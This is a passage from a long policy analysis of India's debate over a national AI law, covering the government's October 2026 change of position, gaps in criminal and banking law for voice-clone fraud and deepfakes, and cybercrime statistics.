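The largest disagreement is over whether to target people who misuse AI or companies that build and deploy it. The home affairs and women's committees mainly want to punish offenders and make platforms act faster. Hindustan Times' *BJP MP to propose bills seeking age checks for children* (2026) describes a similar approach in a bill by Baijayant Panda, also of the BJP, to penalise the misuse of deepfakes. The bill was due to be introduced on 7 August 2026, but adjournments prevented this, according to Hindustan Times' *Children under 13 could be barred from making accounts on social media* (2026). IFF and Pardhi instead want duties that apply before anyone has committed an offence.

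Parliament could do both, but neither would achieve the other's aims. A law against deepfake fraud would do nothing about a biased loan model, and rules for Indian developers would do little to stop a fraudster who had downloaded a free model from abroad. The government could therefore satisfy some of those who have called for legislation by passing a narrow misuse law, while leaving IFF's complaints almost entirely unaddressed.

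India could also pass several AI statutes instead of one. Mausam Noor, then a Trinamool Congress member, introduced a bill in February 2025 to protect employees when employers use AI at work (Thakur, 2025, *AI to Deepfake, 50 Private Members' Bills Tabled in RS*). Other bills in the Rajya Sabha cover only health care and medical education (Digital Policy Alert, *Artificial Intelligence (Human Health and Medical Education) Regulation Act 2026*) or works made by AI (Digital Policy Alert, *Machine Created Intellectual Asset Bill, 2025*). A health statute can specify exactly what a hospital must test, which is difficult in a law that also covers banks and film studios. But with separate statutes, a company that sells one model to hospitals, employers and banks could face three sets of rules, and there would still be no rules for uses that legislators had not anticipated.

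States may add their own AI rules. In April 2026 Karnataka's planning commission drafted a bill with its own labelling duties, penalties and regulator, according to Khaitan & Co. Supporters of a national law could reasonably argue that India should pass one before several states write conflicting laws.

Supporters also disagree about who should enforce the law. IFF wants an enforcer independent of MeitY. Pardhi's bill describes its Ethics Committee as independent, but the central government would set it up and appoint its experts. The women's committee proposes that MeitY and the Home Ministry jointly run a board to review platforms' compliance, which is close to the arrangement IFF objects to.

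### Whether a broad law would threaten free speech

Critics can reasonably fear that a broad AI law would give the government more control over what people say, and some of the supporters' proposals justify that fear. A power to prohibit deepfakes could cover political satire unless the law defined "deepfake" carefully. Karnataka's draft would create a social media regulator and provide for tools to detect fake news, so officials could end up deciding what counts as fake.

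The women's committee went further and recommended mandatory identity checks on all social media, dating and gaming platforms. It had found that fake profiles and anonymous harassment were among the most common forms of online abuse against women. Identity checks would make some abusers easier to trace, but they would also affect people who have good reason to hide their names, including women who write about violent husbands or employers.

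The supporters' best reply is that the government already has considerable power over online speech. It can block content under the IT Act, and it introduced the three-hour limit without a new statute. Without an AI law, these powers would remain. A well-drafted law could restrict them by defining unlawful content narrowly and giving decisions to a body that ministers do not control. IFF can therefore consistently criticise the three-hour limit and want legislation that protects constitutional rights.

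This reply works only if Parliament passes the kind of law that IFF wants. IFF says the DPDP Act did the reverse by weakening people's rights under the Right to Information Act, which lets citizens request government records. IFF has not yet published its own draft. It wrote in The Wire that it was still working out "what specific shape" a statute should take, and the government's lawyers are likely to produce a draft first.

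## The government's case for existing laws and its change of position in October 2026

In March 2026 MeitY held that India could deal with AI through existing laws. By 23 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was saying that the risks of AI warranted a new law. The government had begun to change its position in June, and has only partly explained why.

### The AI Governance Guidelines

MeitY set out its position most fully in the AI Governance Guidelines of 5 November 2025. An advisory committee under the government's Principal Scientific Adviser had released a first version in January 2025. The public had until 27 February to comment, a month longer than MeitY first planned, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology closes consultation* (2025). In July MeitY appointed a new drafting committee, whose instructions included drawing on existing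 laws, according to PIB. The committee's preference for existing laws therefore came partly from its instructions.

The guidelines start from seven principles, or "sutras". Six of them are trust, putting people first, fairness, accountability, systems that people can understand, and safety, which also takes in resilience and sustainability. The seventh, "Innovation over Restraint", is the one that the Internet Freedom Foundation objected to. The drafters based all seven on a report about AI in finance from a committee of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, according to JSA's *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025). MeitY then grouped its recommendations into six pillars across three domains:

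- enablement, which covers infrastructure and capacity building
- regulation, which covers policy and regulation, and risk mitigation
- oversight, which covers accountability and institutions

The institutions are an AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise it, and the AI Safety Institute. BestMediaInfo's *MeitY’s new AI Governance guidelines set seven sutras and a six-pillar framework* lists risk frameworks and incident reporting among their tasks. The government did not set up the coordinating group, the central body in its alternative to a law, until April 2026, after the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology had adopted its report in March. It named the group the AI Governance and Economic Group.

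The guidelines recommend reviewing existing laws for gaps on matters such as liability, copyright and the misuse of generative AI, as IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) notes. One of the guidelines' examples is the law that bans testing for the sex of a foetus, which Parliament passed to prevent sex-selective abortion. MeitY wanted this law reviewed because someone could misuse an AI model that reads medical scans to get round the ban. Closing a gap like this requires amending one health statute, and a comprehensive AI law might not mention it.

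On 19 December 2025 Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told the Rajya Sabha that a new horizontal AI law, meaning one that applies across all sectors, "is not required at this stage". He said sector regulators would enforce existing laws instead. The words "at this stage" allowed the government to change its position later without admitting a mistake.

The Press Information Bureau published his statement under a misleading title, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, so they cannot forbid a company to deploy anything. Prasada also told the house that they introduce no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies under statute. The government can stop a dangerous system that a company has deployed only where another law gives it the power.

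### Why existing laws might be enough

The government's main legal argument is that the IT Act is technology-neutral. An offence such as cheating by impersonation depends on what the offender does, so a fraudster who clones a voice with AI commits the same offence as one who imitates it. Parliament therefore doesn't have to define AI, which is difficult, or amend the definition whenever the technology changes. Officials have also said since at least 2023 that they would regulate AI by the harm it does to users, which would leave most harmless uses unregulated.

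Relying on existing laws works well for crimes but less well for duties that depend on the type of company. In Parliament's 2026 Monsoon Session, the opposition MP Manish Tewari asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries and can claim safe harbour. According to IAPP, Prasada replied that it depends on the service, what the AI system does and the applicable provisions. His answer may be legally correct, but it leaves unclear which duties a chatbot company has and whether someone defamed by its chatbot can sue it.

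MeitY also described existing law carelessly to the committee. In paragraph 178 of Part I, the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology reproduces the ministry's answer on misleading AI outputs, which contains several errors:

- MeitY describes Section 66D of the IT Act as a ban on offensive messages. Section 66D covers cheating by impersonation. The ban on offensive messages was Section 66A, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2015.
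- MeitY cites Section 505 of the Indian Penal Code as a law in current use, though the code ceased to apply to new offences in July 2024.
- MeitY refers to the new criminal code as a bill that "proposes" punishments. It had been an Act since December 2023.

MeitY asked legislators to trust its judgement that existing laws were enough, but it described some of those laws incorrectly. These errors don't prove that the law is inadequate. Section 66D, for example, is more useful against deepfake fraud than MeitY's description suggests.

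A more serious weakness is that part of the law the government relied on was not yet in force. S Krishnan, MeitY's Secretary, argued in December 2025 that the DPDP Act and intellectual property law already covered a fair number of AI issues (The Week, *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI*, 2025). After the committee reported, Singh (2026), in *Communications and Information Technology Committee calls for comprehensive AI law*, described the ministry as relying on the data protection rules and the new three-hour limit for removing deepfakes. The three-hour limit applied by then, but the main duties under the DPDP Act do not start until May 2027, so in March 2026 the government was relying on protections that nobody could enforce for another 14 months. This delay is a better argument for starting the Act sooner than for writing another one.

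*Laws to Mitigate the Risks of AI*, in the 16–31 March 2026 issue of the government magazine *New India Samachar*, lists laws India already has, including the IT Act and the new criminal code. Before the list, it says that it is "necessary to enact laws" against problems such as bias and deepfakes, which looks like support for the committee when read out of context.

### Sector regulators

The government's second argument is that sector regulators know their own fields. The best evidence for this comes from the RBI. According to IAPP, it published draft guidance on 24 June 2026 on how lenders and credit information companies should manage the risks of the models they use, expressly including AI systems and models from outside suppliers.

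That would help when a company sells banks a biased loan-scoring model. The company might still have no direct duty to check its model, but a bank that had to manage the risks of models it buys could refuse to buy one without evidence of testing. The RBI can impose this requirement on banks without an AI statute because it supervises them and understands lending.

But the guidance was still a draft in June, and a regulator can put this sort of pressure only on developers whose customers it supervises. A company that sells recruitment software to ordinary employers would not face that pressure.

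### The worry about slowing Indian firms

The third argument, which officials pressed most, was that an early law could hold back Indian companies. Krishnan told a meeting of Assocham, a large business association, that "under no circumstances do we want to get in the way of innovation". He wanted to avoid a new law "unless you absolutely have to", partly because India already has so many. Outlook Business' *Govt to Focus on Innovation in AI Space, Regulate When Required* quotes him as saying that "regulation is not the priority today", although he added that the government would legislate if needed. Vaishnaw also put innovation ahead of tight regulation at the launch of two government reports on AI, according to Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*.

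The government had some reason to worry. On 1 March 2024 MeitY told platforms in an advisory to get explicit government permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born head of the American AI company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", and start-up founders also complained. Two weeks later MeitY withdrew the permission requirement but kept a request for labels. The objections were reasonable, because a small company could not have known how long permission would take or what would count as unreliable.

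That episode is a good argument against making developers wait for a licence, but it does not show that every AI law would slow firms down. The cost to industry would depend on what the law contained, and no draft existed in March 2026. The committee asked for a law against misuse. If Parliament responded with a few new offences covering fraud and the making of abusive deepfakes, honest developers would have almost nothing extra to do. A duty to test hiring or lending systems would cost more, but The Week's account of the Assocham speech includes no estimate of how much.

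### The Home Ministry and the Digital India Act

The Home Ministry, which is responsible for internal security and coordinates national work on cybercrime, told the committee that the legal framework was "gradually evolving" and that the government was drafting a Digital India Act to deal with AI (paragraph 18 of Part II of the committee's report). But MeitY, which would be responsible for such an Act, was telling the same committee that existing laws were adequate.

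The two positions are compatible, because a ministry can think that a law works for now and still want to replace it. But a replacement meant to deal with AI suggests that somebody in government considered the IT Act inadequate, and the committee could have asked which part.

The proposed Digital India Act was also weak support for the Home Ministry's position. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, presented the plan in Bengaluru on 9 March 2023, after discussing a replacement for the IT Act during 2022. In his slides, he proposed regulating high-risk AI systems and asked whether platforms should keep safe harbour at all. A month later, Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government was not considering a law on AI. The two statements could both be true if AI was to be one chapter in a general internet law, but together they gave companies little idea of what to expect.

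MeitY had hoped to publish a draft of the Digital India Act in 2023. It had still not published one after the 2024 general election, and Chandrasekhar had left the government. *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled* (Singh, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the plan had not progressed. Three months later, the committee nevertheless wrote that it hoped Parliament would pass the Act soon.

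The Act has still not become law. IAPP suggested in July 2026 that the government might include its new AI provisions in the long-planned overhaul of the IT Act. Parliament could then settle questions such as the legal status of chatbots in the same law as safe harbour, but the AI provisions would be tied to a project that has already missed several deadlines.

### From June to October 2026

Press reports in October contrasted Vaishnaw's remarks with the government's statement of December 2025, but the change was less sudden than that contrast suggests. He had already told the news agency PTI in June that there was "a requirement for a new law", because the world had changed so much since Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000. Azdhan (2026), in *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law, reversing MeitY’s own position*, pointed out that calling for a new law also contradicted the minister's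 parliamentary answer of 2023.

On 3 July Krishnan said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to DT Next's *Roll out of separate AI law in offing, says Krishnan*, but he maintained that existing provisions had been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes. He would not give a date, because officials can prepare a draft but do not control when a bill comes out. On 9 July he said that MeitY would consult different groups and begin drafting, IAPP reported.

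Three months later, on 8 October, Vaishnaw announced an earlier stage of the process. He said at the launch of a World Bank report on AI that MeitY would publish a consultation paper within 30 days. *'Time has come'* (Business Today, 2026) reported his view that AI must now be regulated. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) reported that the paper would "form the basis for the regulations on AI". But Vaishnaw also said that AI "cannot be regulated by just having a law".

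In India "regulations" can mean a statute, rules under the IT Act, or both, so the speech did not commit the government to a bill. He was clearer on 23 October, when he said at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi that the risks had crossed a "threshold" at which India should make a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that he spoke of both a law and more regulation. He also wanted human oversight across AI systems and their uses, and called on the countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology.

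By 23 October, the minister had agreed with the committee that India should have an AI law, but he had not said whether it would be comprehensive.

### The techno-legal approach

Vaishnaw's remark that a law is not enough comes from what the government calls its techno-legal approach, which combines legal duties with technical tools. He promoted it at Davos in January 2026, according to Digital India's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (2026). *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says* (Patel, 2026) reported that he wanted Indian-made tools whose results would stand up in court.

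The law can make it a crime to use a deepfake of a company director to trick staff into transferring money, and it can require platforms to label AI-made video. A watermark, a signal hidden in the file, can help a platform apply the label automatically. If the fraudster has removed the watermark, detection software may still find traces of AI generation, and an investigator can present the result as evidence. The legal duty gives platforms a reason to use these tools, and they would have trouble complying without them.

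Detection software makes mistakes, and deepfake makers can adapt to it. Watermarks and detectors also don't help much with a lender that openly uses an unfair model. Someone has to test the model and have the power to order changes. The government funds work on bias, but a bias-testing tool achieves little if a company can decline to use it.

The funding is also modest. IAPP reported that by July 2026 the IndiaAI Mission was supporting 13 projects on subjects such as deepfake detection, bias and privacy. If the programme's whole original budget of ₹20.46 crore for safe and trusted AI were split evenly among them, each would get about ₹1.6 crore (16 million rupees).

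Vaishnaw presents the techno-legal approach as an alternative to relying on a law alone, which the committee didn't propose. It asked several ministries to keep it informed about technical tools, such as software that detects mule accounts, and separately asked the government to explore a statute. The main difference is that the committee wanted the government to consider one comprehensive law against misuse, while a techno-legal framework may or may not include one. MeitY could build the framework from amended rules, technical standards and research funding, without a new Act.

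The minister also said on 8 October that industry would have to take the main responsibility for dealing with risks such as cyber-attacks and deepfakes, according to IANS. This is sensible because companies know their own systems best, but without a legal duty and a regulator to check on them, it would differ little from the voluntary commitments in the AI Governance Guidelines.

### The consultation paper and its delay

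Vaishnaw said on 8 October that safety would be the most important part of the consultation paper. He promised that it would also cover deepfakes, training for workers and measures to ensure that nobody is left behind. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* (2026) adds psychological risks to the list. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) describes the consultation paper as the foundation of a techno-legal framework.

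Some of these subjects need no AI law. The government can pay for training out of its budget, for example. The effect of rules on safety and psychological risks would depend on who had to do what. A chatbot company might have to test how its product responds to a suicidal user, report serious incidents to a regulator, or simply publish a policy. These burdens are very different, and it isn't clear from the minister's list which he has in mind. On 23 October he named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI quickly, but according to EconoTimes he did not set out draft obligations for them.

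He also promoted AI in the speech announcing the paper. Aryan reports plans to approve a list of companies that could bid for AI projects in central and state departments, and to guarantee the use of AI chips for up to five years. This gives the government a direct interest in the success of companies it may soon regulate. It could also write safety conditions into its contracts without waiting for Parliament.

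The 30-day deadline passed on 7 November. Vaishnaw had already loosened the timetable on 23 October, when he promised the paper only in the "coming weeks". On 6 December Hindustan Times reported that the paper was delayed and that MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models. The newspaper linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

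That announcement came four weeks after the original deadline, so it cannot explain why MeitY missed that deadline. It might justify a further delay, because a paper focused on deepfakes would look incomplete if AI could also weaken the encryption that banks rely on. But advanced models keep changing, and if MeitY waits for them to stop, it may never publish. MeitY could ask the public about fraud, liability and testing now and cover encryption in a separate paper.

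### What caused the change

The government has given only a general reason for changing its position. Vaishnaw said in June that the IT Act belonged to a different era, but his ministry had been satisfied with the Act as recently as December 2025. EconoTimes noted that he did not explain on 23 October what had prompted the change.

The timing suggests that AI-driven cyber-attacks may have played a part. In early June the RBI gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of the gaps in their defences against the most advanced AI models. On 5 June a deputy governor, Swaminathan Janakiraman, said that "Mythos-class" models were under discussion within government, IAPP reported. Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model in April because of the model's hacking ability. Within a week of Janakiraman's briefing, Vaishnaw called for a new law.

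In mid-October CERT-In issued a "critical" warning about AI agents with access to sensitive data and about attackers who use AI tools. About a week later the minister said the risks had crossed a threshold.

None of this proves that cyber-attacks changed Vaishnaw's mind. When Krishnan discussed a new law in July, coverage focused mostly on familiar problems. Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Mulls Separate AI Regulation* (2026) presented the shift as a response to online fraud, deepfakes and synthetic content, and Vaishnaw dwelt on deepfakes on 8 October. Several pressures may have built up together.

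The case for crediting the committee with the change is even weaker. Its report came out about ten weeks before Vaishnaw's June interview, so it could have influenced him, and a request from a committee chaired by a member of his own party may have made it easier for him to change position. But neither he nor Krishnan mentions the committee in the remarks reported by DT Next, IANS and EconoTimes. Two other parliamentary committees had asked for new laws in the preceding months, and the timing of their requests fits about as well.

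MeitY's formal reply would be better evidence of whether the committee influenced the government. It was due by 30 June 2026, about three weeks after the minister said publicly that India needed a new law, so merely defending existing laws would have been awkward. If MeitY accepted the recommendation and described work that began because of it, the committee could fairly claim some credit. If MeitY replied that the government was already exploring a law, the committee's influence would remain unclear.

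### The committee's AI agenda for 2026–27

The committee has decided to examine AI again in its 2026–27 term. According to Rediff's *Parliamentary Panel To Tackle Social Media, AI, Cybersecurity* (2026), an official bulletin on 28 October listed 17 subjects for the term, including the regulation of synthetically generated information (the IT Rules' term for AI-made content), AI safety controls, ethical standards and guardrails for AI development.

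This agenda goes beyond the misuse law the committee asked for in March, because safety controls and development guardrails concern the companies that build AI, including those whose customers do not misuse it. The inquiry also lets members question MeitY about the consultation paper and hear from the academics, consumer groups and victims' organisations that were missing from the first inquiry.

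## Whether existing law reaches AI-driven fraud and deepfakes

The committee gave fraud, intimidation and deepfakes as its main reasons for wanting an AI law. Existing criminal law covers someone who clones a voice to steal money. But it places much lighter duties on the companies whose services the thief uses, and in 2025 police opened only about one case for every 50 complaints of financial cyber fraud.

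### The offences and their penalties

The Home Ministry's list of relevant laws, which the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology reproduces in paragraph 18 of Part II, gives section numbers for the IT Act but no penalties, and the entry for the new criminal code is a heading with nothing under it. These are the main provisions:

| Provision | What it punishes | Maximum penalty |
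|---|---|---|
| IT Act, s. 66C | Dishonestly using another person's password, electronic signature or other "unique identification feature" | 3 years and ₹1 lakh (100,000 rupees) |
| IT Act, s. 66D | Cheating by personation through a computer or communication device | 3 years and ₹1 lakh |
| IT Act, s. 66E | Capturing, publishing or sending an image of someone's private area without consent | 3 years or ₹2 lakh, or both |
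| IT Act, s. 67 | Publishing or sending obscene material | 3 years and ₹5 lakh (first conviction) |
| IT Act, s. 67A | Publishing or sending sexually explicit material | 5 years and ₹10 lakh (first conviction) |
| Criminal code, s. 318(4) | Cheating someone into handing over property | 7 years and a fine |
| Criminal code, s. 319 | Cheating by personation | 5 years or a fine, or both |
| Criminal code, s. 336 | Forgery | 2 years or a fine, or both; 7 years and a fine if meant for cheating; 3 years and a fine if meant to harm a reputation |
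| Criminal code, s. 356 | Defamation | 2 years or a fine, or both, or community service |

None of these provisions mentions AI, but they still cover AI-driven fraud, because personation is the same offence with or without a cloned voice. The offence of forgery probably applies too, because the IT Act's definition of an electronic record includes sound sent in electronic form.

The law fits sexual deepfakes less well. A fake nude doesn't show the victim's own body, so a defendant can argue that Section 66E does not apply. Sections 67 and 67A do apply to fakes, but only to publishing or sending them. A man who makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague and keeps it on his phone may commit no offence under either section. Section 67B does cover making such images, but only of children. Section 67 also depends on whether the material is obscene, not on whether the victim consented. A fake video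 of a married woman kissing a stranger could do her serious harm without being obscene. It might be defamatory, but she would have to take that complaint to a magistrate herself.

The home affairs committee objected that many IT Act offences are bailable and carry low penalties, according to Pajnoo. In fraud cases, prosecutors can avoid this problem by charging the seven-year offence in the criminal code, unless courts hold that the IT Act displaces it. In *Sharat Babu Digumarti* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the IT Act's obscenity provisions displaced those of the old penal code for electronic material. The Bombay High Court applied similar reasoning to cheating in *Gagan Harsh Sharma* (2018), a case about stolen company data. If courts did the same for voice-cloning fraud, an offender could face three years instead of seven because he used a computer. Parliament could prevent this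 with a short amendment to the IT Act.

### A voice-clone fraud of ₹5 lakh

Suppose a scammer copies a young man's voice from videos he has posted publicly. The scammer phones the man's aunt in that voice, claims to be in hospital after an accident and persuades her to transfer ₹5 lakh. The money goes to a mule account that its owner has rented out. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a similar case in Kolkata, where a 67-year-old man sent ₹95,990 in under an hour to help someone who sounded like an acquaintance.

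The caller has committed cheating and personation, and probably forgery. He may also have broken Section 66C, if a voice counts as a "unique identification feature". But copying the voice probably won't breach the DPDP Act even after May 2027, because the Act excludes personal data that people have made public themselves. MeitY told the committee that this exclusion benefits AI research.

The company that made the voice tool is an accomplice only if it intentionally helped with the fraud. Neither the IT Act nor the criminal code requires it to check that people have agreed to have their voices copied. If it runs the tool as an online service, the February 2026 amendments to the IT Rules may require it to label the output and take reasonable steps against unlawful fakes. These duties wouldn't apply to a caller who runs a downloaded model on his own laptop.

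If the call came through a messaging app, the app is an intermediary and isn't liable for what the caller said. Its duty to remove unlawful content doesn't help the aunt, because a live call leaves nothing online to remove. The IT Rules give the app 72 hours after a lawful order to hand investigators the information it holds. But according to Sharma's summary of the women's committee's report, most platforms respond only to requests made through treaties between governments, which can take several months.

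If the caller used an ordinary phone line, the telecom company had to verify the identity of whoever bought the SIM card. Under the Telecommunications Act, 2023, getting a SIM by fraud or impersonation is an offence punishable by up to three years in prison. The company must also disconnect numbers when the government orders it to. Mehta (2026) reported in *Centre Blocks 3,718 Fraudulent Apps, Saves ₹11,158 Crore From Cyber Fraud* that the authorities had blocked more than 1.57 million SIM cards by 30 June 2026. But telecom companies have no general duty to detect voice cloning or to repay the people it deceives.

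The owner of a mule account can go to prison for receiving property obtained by cheating, but only if he knew or had reason to believe that the money came from cheating. A student who rented out his account for a few thousand rupees may say he did not know. Neither the IT Act nor the criminal code makes lending a bank account an offence in itself.

### What the banks owe the victim

The aunt's best chance of compensation would be from her bank, but she authorised the payment, and the rules mostly protect customers against unauthorised payments.

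The RBI has revised these rules for transactions from 1 January 2027. Its press release described the draft as extending protection beyond unauthorised payments to other kinds of fraud. The version for rural banks, RBI's *Reserve Bank of India (Rural Co-operative Banks – Responsible Business Conduct) Third Amendment Directions* (2026), adds payments that a criminal makes with stolen credentials and payments that a customer approves "under coercion or duress". It doesn't expressly add payments that a customer makes because someone deceived her. The aunt's protection could therefore depend on the caller's story. If he had pretended to be a kidnapped nephew, she could argue duress, but a fake hospital bill is harder to fit into the definition. Fox Mandal's *RBI Revises Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Transactions* describes a parallel change for commercial banks.

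When a covered fraud results from the customer's own negligence, the directions for rural banks offer compensation only if the loss is ₹50,000 or less. The compensation is capped at ₹25,000, can be claimed only once in a lifetime, and covers only frauds in the first year of the new rules. The customer must report the fraud within five days. A loss of ₹5 lakh is ten times the ₹50,000 limit, and the Kolkata victim's loss would also have been too large. The bank must prove that the customer is liable, which helps people who cannot investigate a payment system themselves.

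The bank that holds the mule account must check its customers' identities, but AI can help criminals pass these checks too. In June 2026 the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), the Home Ministry's cybercrime unit, warned that fraudsters were persuading people to blink and turn their heads on camera. The fraudsters then used the footage to make deepfakes that could pass a bank's video identity check, according to The Pioneer's *Centre warns of AI-driven cyber fraud threats targeting financial systems, issues advisory* (2026).

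The bank holding the mule account also has little money at stake under the new compensation scheme. When a victim of domestic fraud receives the full ₹25,000, the RBI pays ₹19,118 of it and that bank pays ₹2,941.

### How police and banks trace the money

If the aunt realises quickly what has happened, she can call the 1930 helpline or use the National Cybercrime Reporting Portal. Her complaint goes to a system that connects police with banks so they can trace the money and freeze what remains in the mule account or accounts further along the chain. She can later apply online for a refund, according to TaxGuru's *Recovery and Refund of Defrauded Amounts* (2026). By June 2025 the system connected 431 banks, and staff from 45 large banks and financial institutions worked alongside police at an I4C centre.

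Other systems try to stop the payment from going through. Banks share details of suspected mule accounts through I4C's Suspect Registry. The registry had circulated more than 2.7 million of these accounts and led banks to decline transactions worth ₹9,518 crore, according to News On AIR's *Govt Saves Over ₹8,600 Crore in Cyber Fraud Cases* (2026). MuleHunter, a tool from the RBI's innovation arm, uses machine learning to find accounts that behave like mule accounts before anyone complains about them. The telecom department's Financial Fraud Risk Indicator warns banks about phone numbers linked to fraud. It prevented suspected losses of ₹5,043.73 crore in its first 15 months, according to Governance Now's *₹5,000 crore saved from suspected financial fraud* (2026).

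Adding these totals could count a payment twice if two systems flagged it. A criminal can also ask the victim to try another account after a payment fails. Even so, the systems probably do more against fraud than a new offence would, and the government built them without an AI law.

### What the official figures count

| Period | Complaints | Reported losses | Money frozen | Police cases opened |
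|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–25 | 6.59 million | ₹55,050 crore | ₹8,189 crore | 195,000 |
| 2024 | 2.27 million | ₹22,845 crore | Not given | 66,370 |
| 2025 | 2.82 million | ₹22,495 crore | Not given | 55,484 |
| January–June 2026 | 1.27 million | ₹10,178 crore | ₹2,969 crore | Not given |

The five-year totals come from Ranjan (2026), in *Cyber fraud reporting system helped save Rs 11K crore since 2021*, the annual figures from ThePrint, and the 2026 figures from Outlook Money's *Cyber fraud complaints continue to rise Maharashtra records highest losses*. Complaints and losses in the first half of 2026 were both about 10 per cent below half their 2025 totals, despite the Outlook Money headline.

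The average reported loss in 2025 was about ₹80,000, but older people lost far more. According to ANI's *Cyber Fraud* (2026), 103,488 senior citizens reported losses of ₹4,005 crore that year, or about ₹3.9 lakh each. The aunt's loss is therefore close to what an older victim typically reports, and the RBI's scheme for small losses would not cover most of it.

The government says its reporting system has "saved" more than ₹11,158 crore since 2021. This almost exactly matches the combined amounts frozen in 2021–25 and the first half of 2026, so "saved" appears to mean frozen, not returned. Ease My Prep, an exam-preparation site, puts refunds at only ₹323 crore, or 3 per cent of the ₹10,718 crore frozen between 2021 and May 2026. The site is a weak source, but official figures are hard to find. The RBI told the finance ministry that it does not keep data on refunds, and the National Crime Records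 Bureau (NCRB) keeps none on money lost or recovered, according to The Pioneer's *Telangana ranked first in cyber fraud* (2026).

Banks froze about 29 per cent of reported losses in the first half of 2026, up from 15 per cent over the previous five years. Home Ministry sources told ThePrint that police opened fewer cases in 2025 because banks and police were blocking money before complaints became formal cases. That may explain part of the fall in cases. But fraudsters still got most of the money, and attempting fraud is a crime even if a bank freezes the proceeds.

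None of these figures covers charges or convictions, but the number of cases opened sets a rough upper limit on both. Even if every case from 2025 ended in a conviction, about 98 per cent of complaints would have led to none, unless many cases combined several complaints. The NCRB's published conviction rates for cybercrime leave out complaints that never became cases.

The NCRB's figures also reflect how readily police in each state register fraud. Telangana recorded 18,922 of India's 29,758 cyber-fraud cases in 2024, or 64 per cent, while Maharashtra, which has more than three times as many people, recorded 2,827. Maharashtra had the highest reported losses of any state in the first half of 2026, so it is unlikely to have had so little fraud two years earlier. Bank statistics are no more reliable. According to TaxGuru, banks reported 293,239 card and internet frauds in 2023–24 but only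 5,997 in 2025–26. The drop more likely reflects a change in what banks report than a 98 per cent fall in fraud.

No official figure shows how much of this fraud involves AI. Seth notes that the government does not count voice-clone fraud separately. The closest category in the NCRB's published breakdown is "fraud call or vishing", which had 1,264 cases in 2024 and includes calls by people using their own voices. Investment scams accounted for more than three-quarters of the money lost in 2025, and some of them use deepfakes of famous people to attract victims, but the data don't show how many. The committee therefore could not tell whether AI was behind 1 per cent of fraud or half of it. The government could find out fairly cheaply by adding a question to the complaint form, although victims won't always know that a voice was fake.

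### Deepfakes of famous people and of everyone else

Celebrities have had considerable success in court without an AI law. In September 2023 the Delhi High Court barred several defendants from exploiting the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image and voice, including through AI. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court granted the singer Arijit Singh an interim order against companies offering AI copies of his voice. The court considered that providing a tool that turns any voice into a celebrity's without permission violated the celebrity's rights, so judges can sometimes reach toolmakers under existing law. In September 2025 the Delhi High Court gave Google and others 72 hours from receiving notice to remove listed links that misused the actor Aishwarya Rai Bachchan's identity.

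Most of these orders are interim, so judges have not fully tested the reasoning at trial. The orders also rely partly on the commercial value of a famous person's identity. A schoolteacher has the same right to privacy as an actor but would find it harder to show that her voice has a market value. She would also have to pay a lawyer, and would probably have to start in a lower court because the Delhi High Court generally hears civil suits only if they are worth more than ₹2 crore.

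Criminal law can work for well-known victims too. After a deepfake of the actor Rashmika Mandanna spread in November 2023, Delhi police opened a case under the old penal code's forgery provisions and Sections 66C and 66E of the IT Act. They arrested a man about ten weeks later.

A victim without a lawyer can complain to the cybercrime portal or to the platform, which must remove intimate images and impersonations within hours. The committee asked the Home Ministry how long social media companies actually took to remove such material. In paragraph 21, the ministry described how I4C forwards links and follows up its requests, but gave no response time, so the official record does not show how quickly an ordinary victim gets help. The women's committee found that a delay of even a few hours can let an image go viral.

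### Missing offences, missing duties or weak enforcement

Existing law lacks only a few offences. Parliament could make it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to lend a bank account recklessly, and could settle the overlap between the IT Act and the criminal code. A short amending bill could do all of this, as could the home affairs committee's proposed cybercrime law.

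The gap in toolmakers' duties is a better argument for an AI law. A statute could require voice-cloning services to get the speaker's consent and keep records that help police identify a customer who commits fraud. These rules would make commercial services harder to misuse, but not models that criminals have already downloaded.

Weak enforcement affects far more victims than either gap, and an AI law would do little about it. The women's committee found that most states lack adequate tools for detecting deepfakes. Section 78 of the IT Act allows only officers ranked Inspector or above to investigate offences under the Act, which limits how many police can take on a case. Parliament could lower that rank, but policing is a state responsibility, so the states would still have to hire and train the investigators.

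A change to banking rules would probably do the most to help someone in the aunt's position. Since October 2024 Britain has generally required banks to reimburse people tricked into making such payments, up to a limit, with the cost split equally between the sending and receiving banks. If India did the same, the bank holding the mule account would owe ₹2.5 lakh and have a strong reason to look for such accounts. The RBI could also make banks delay large first-time payments, which would give the aunt time to ring her nephew back. It published a discussion paper on payment safeguards in April 2026, according to TaxGuru's *Rise in Digital Payment Frauds* (2026), and it can set rules for banks without an AI law.

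## Labels on AI-generated content and how far rules can go without a new statute

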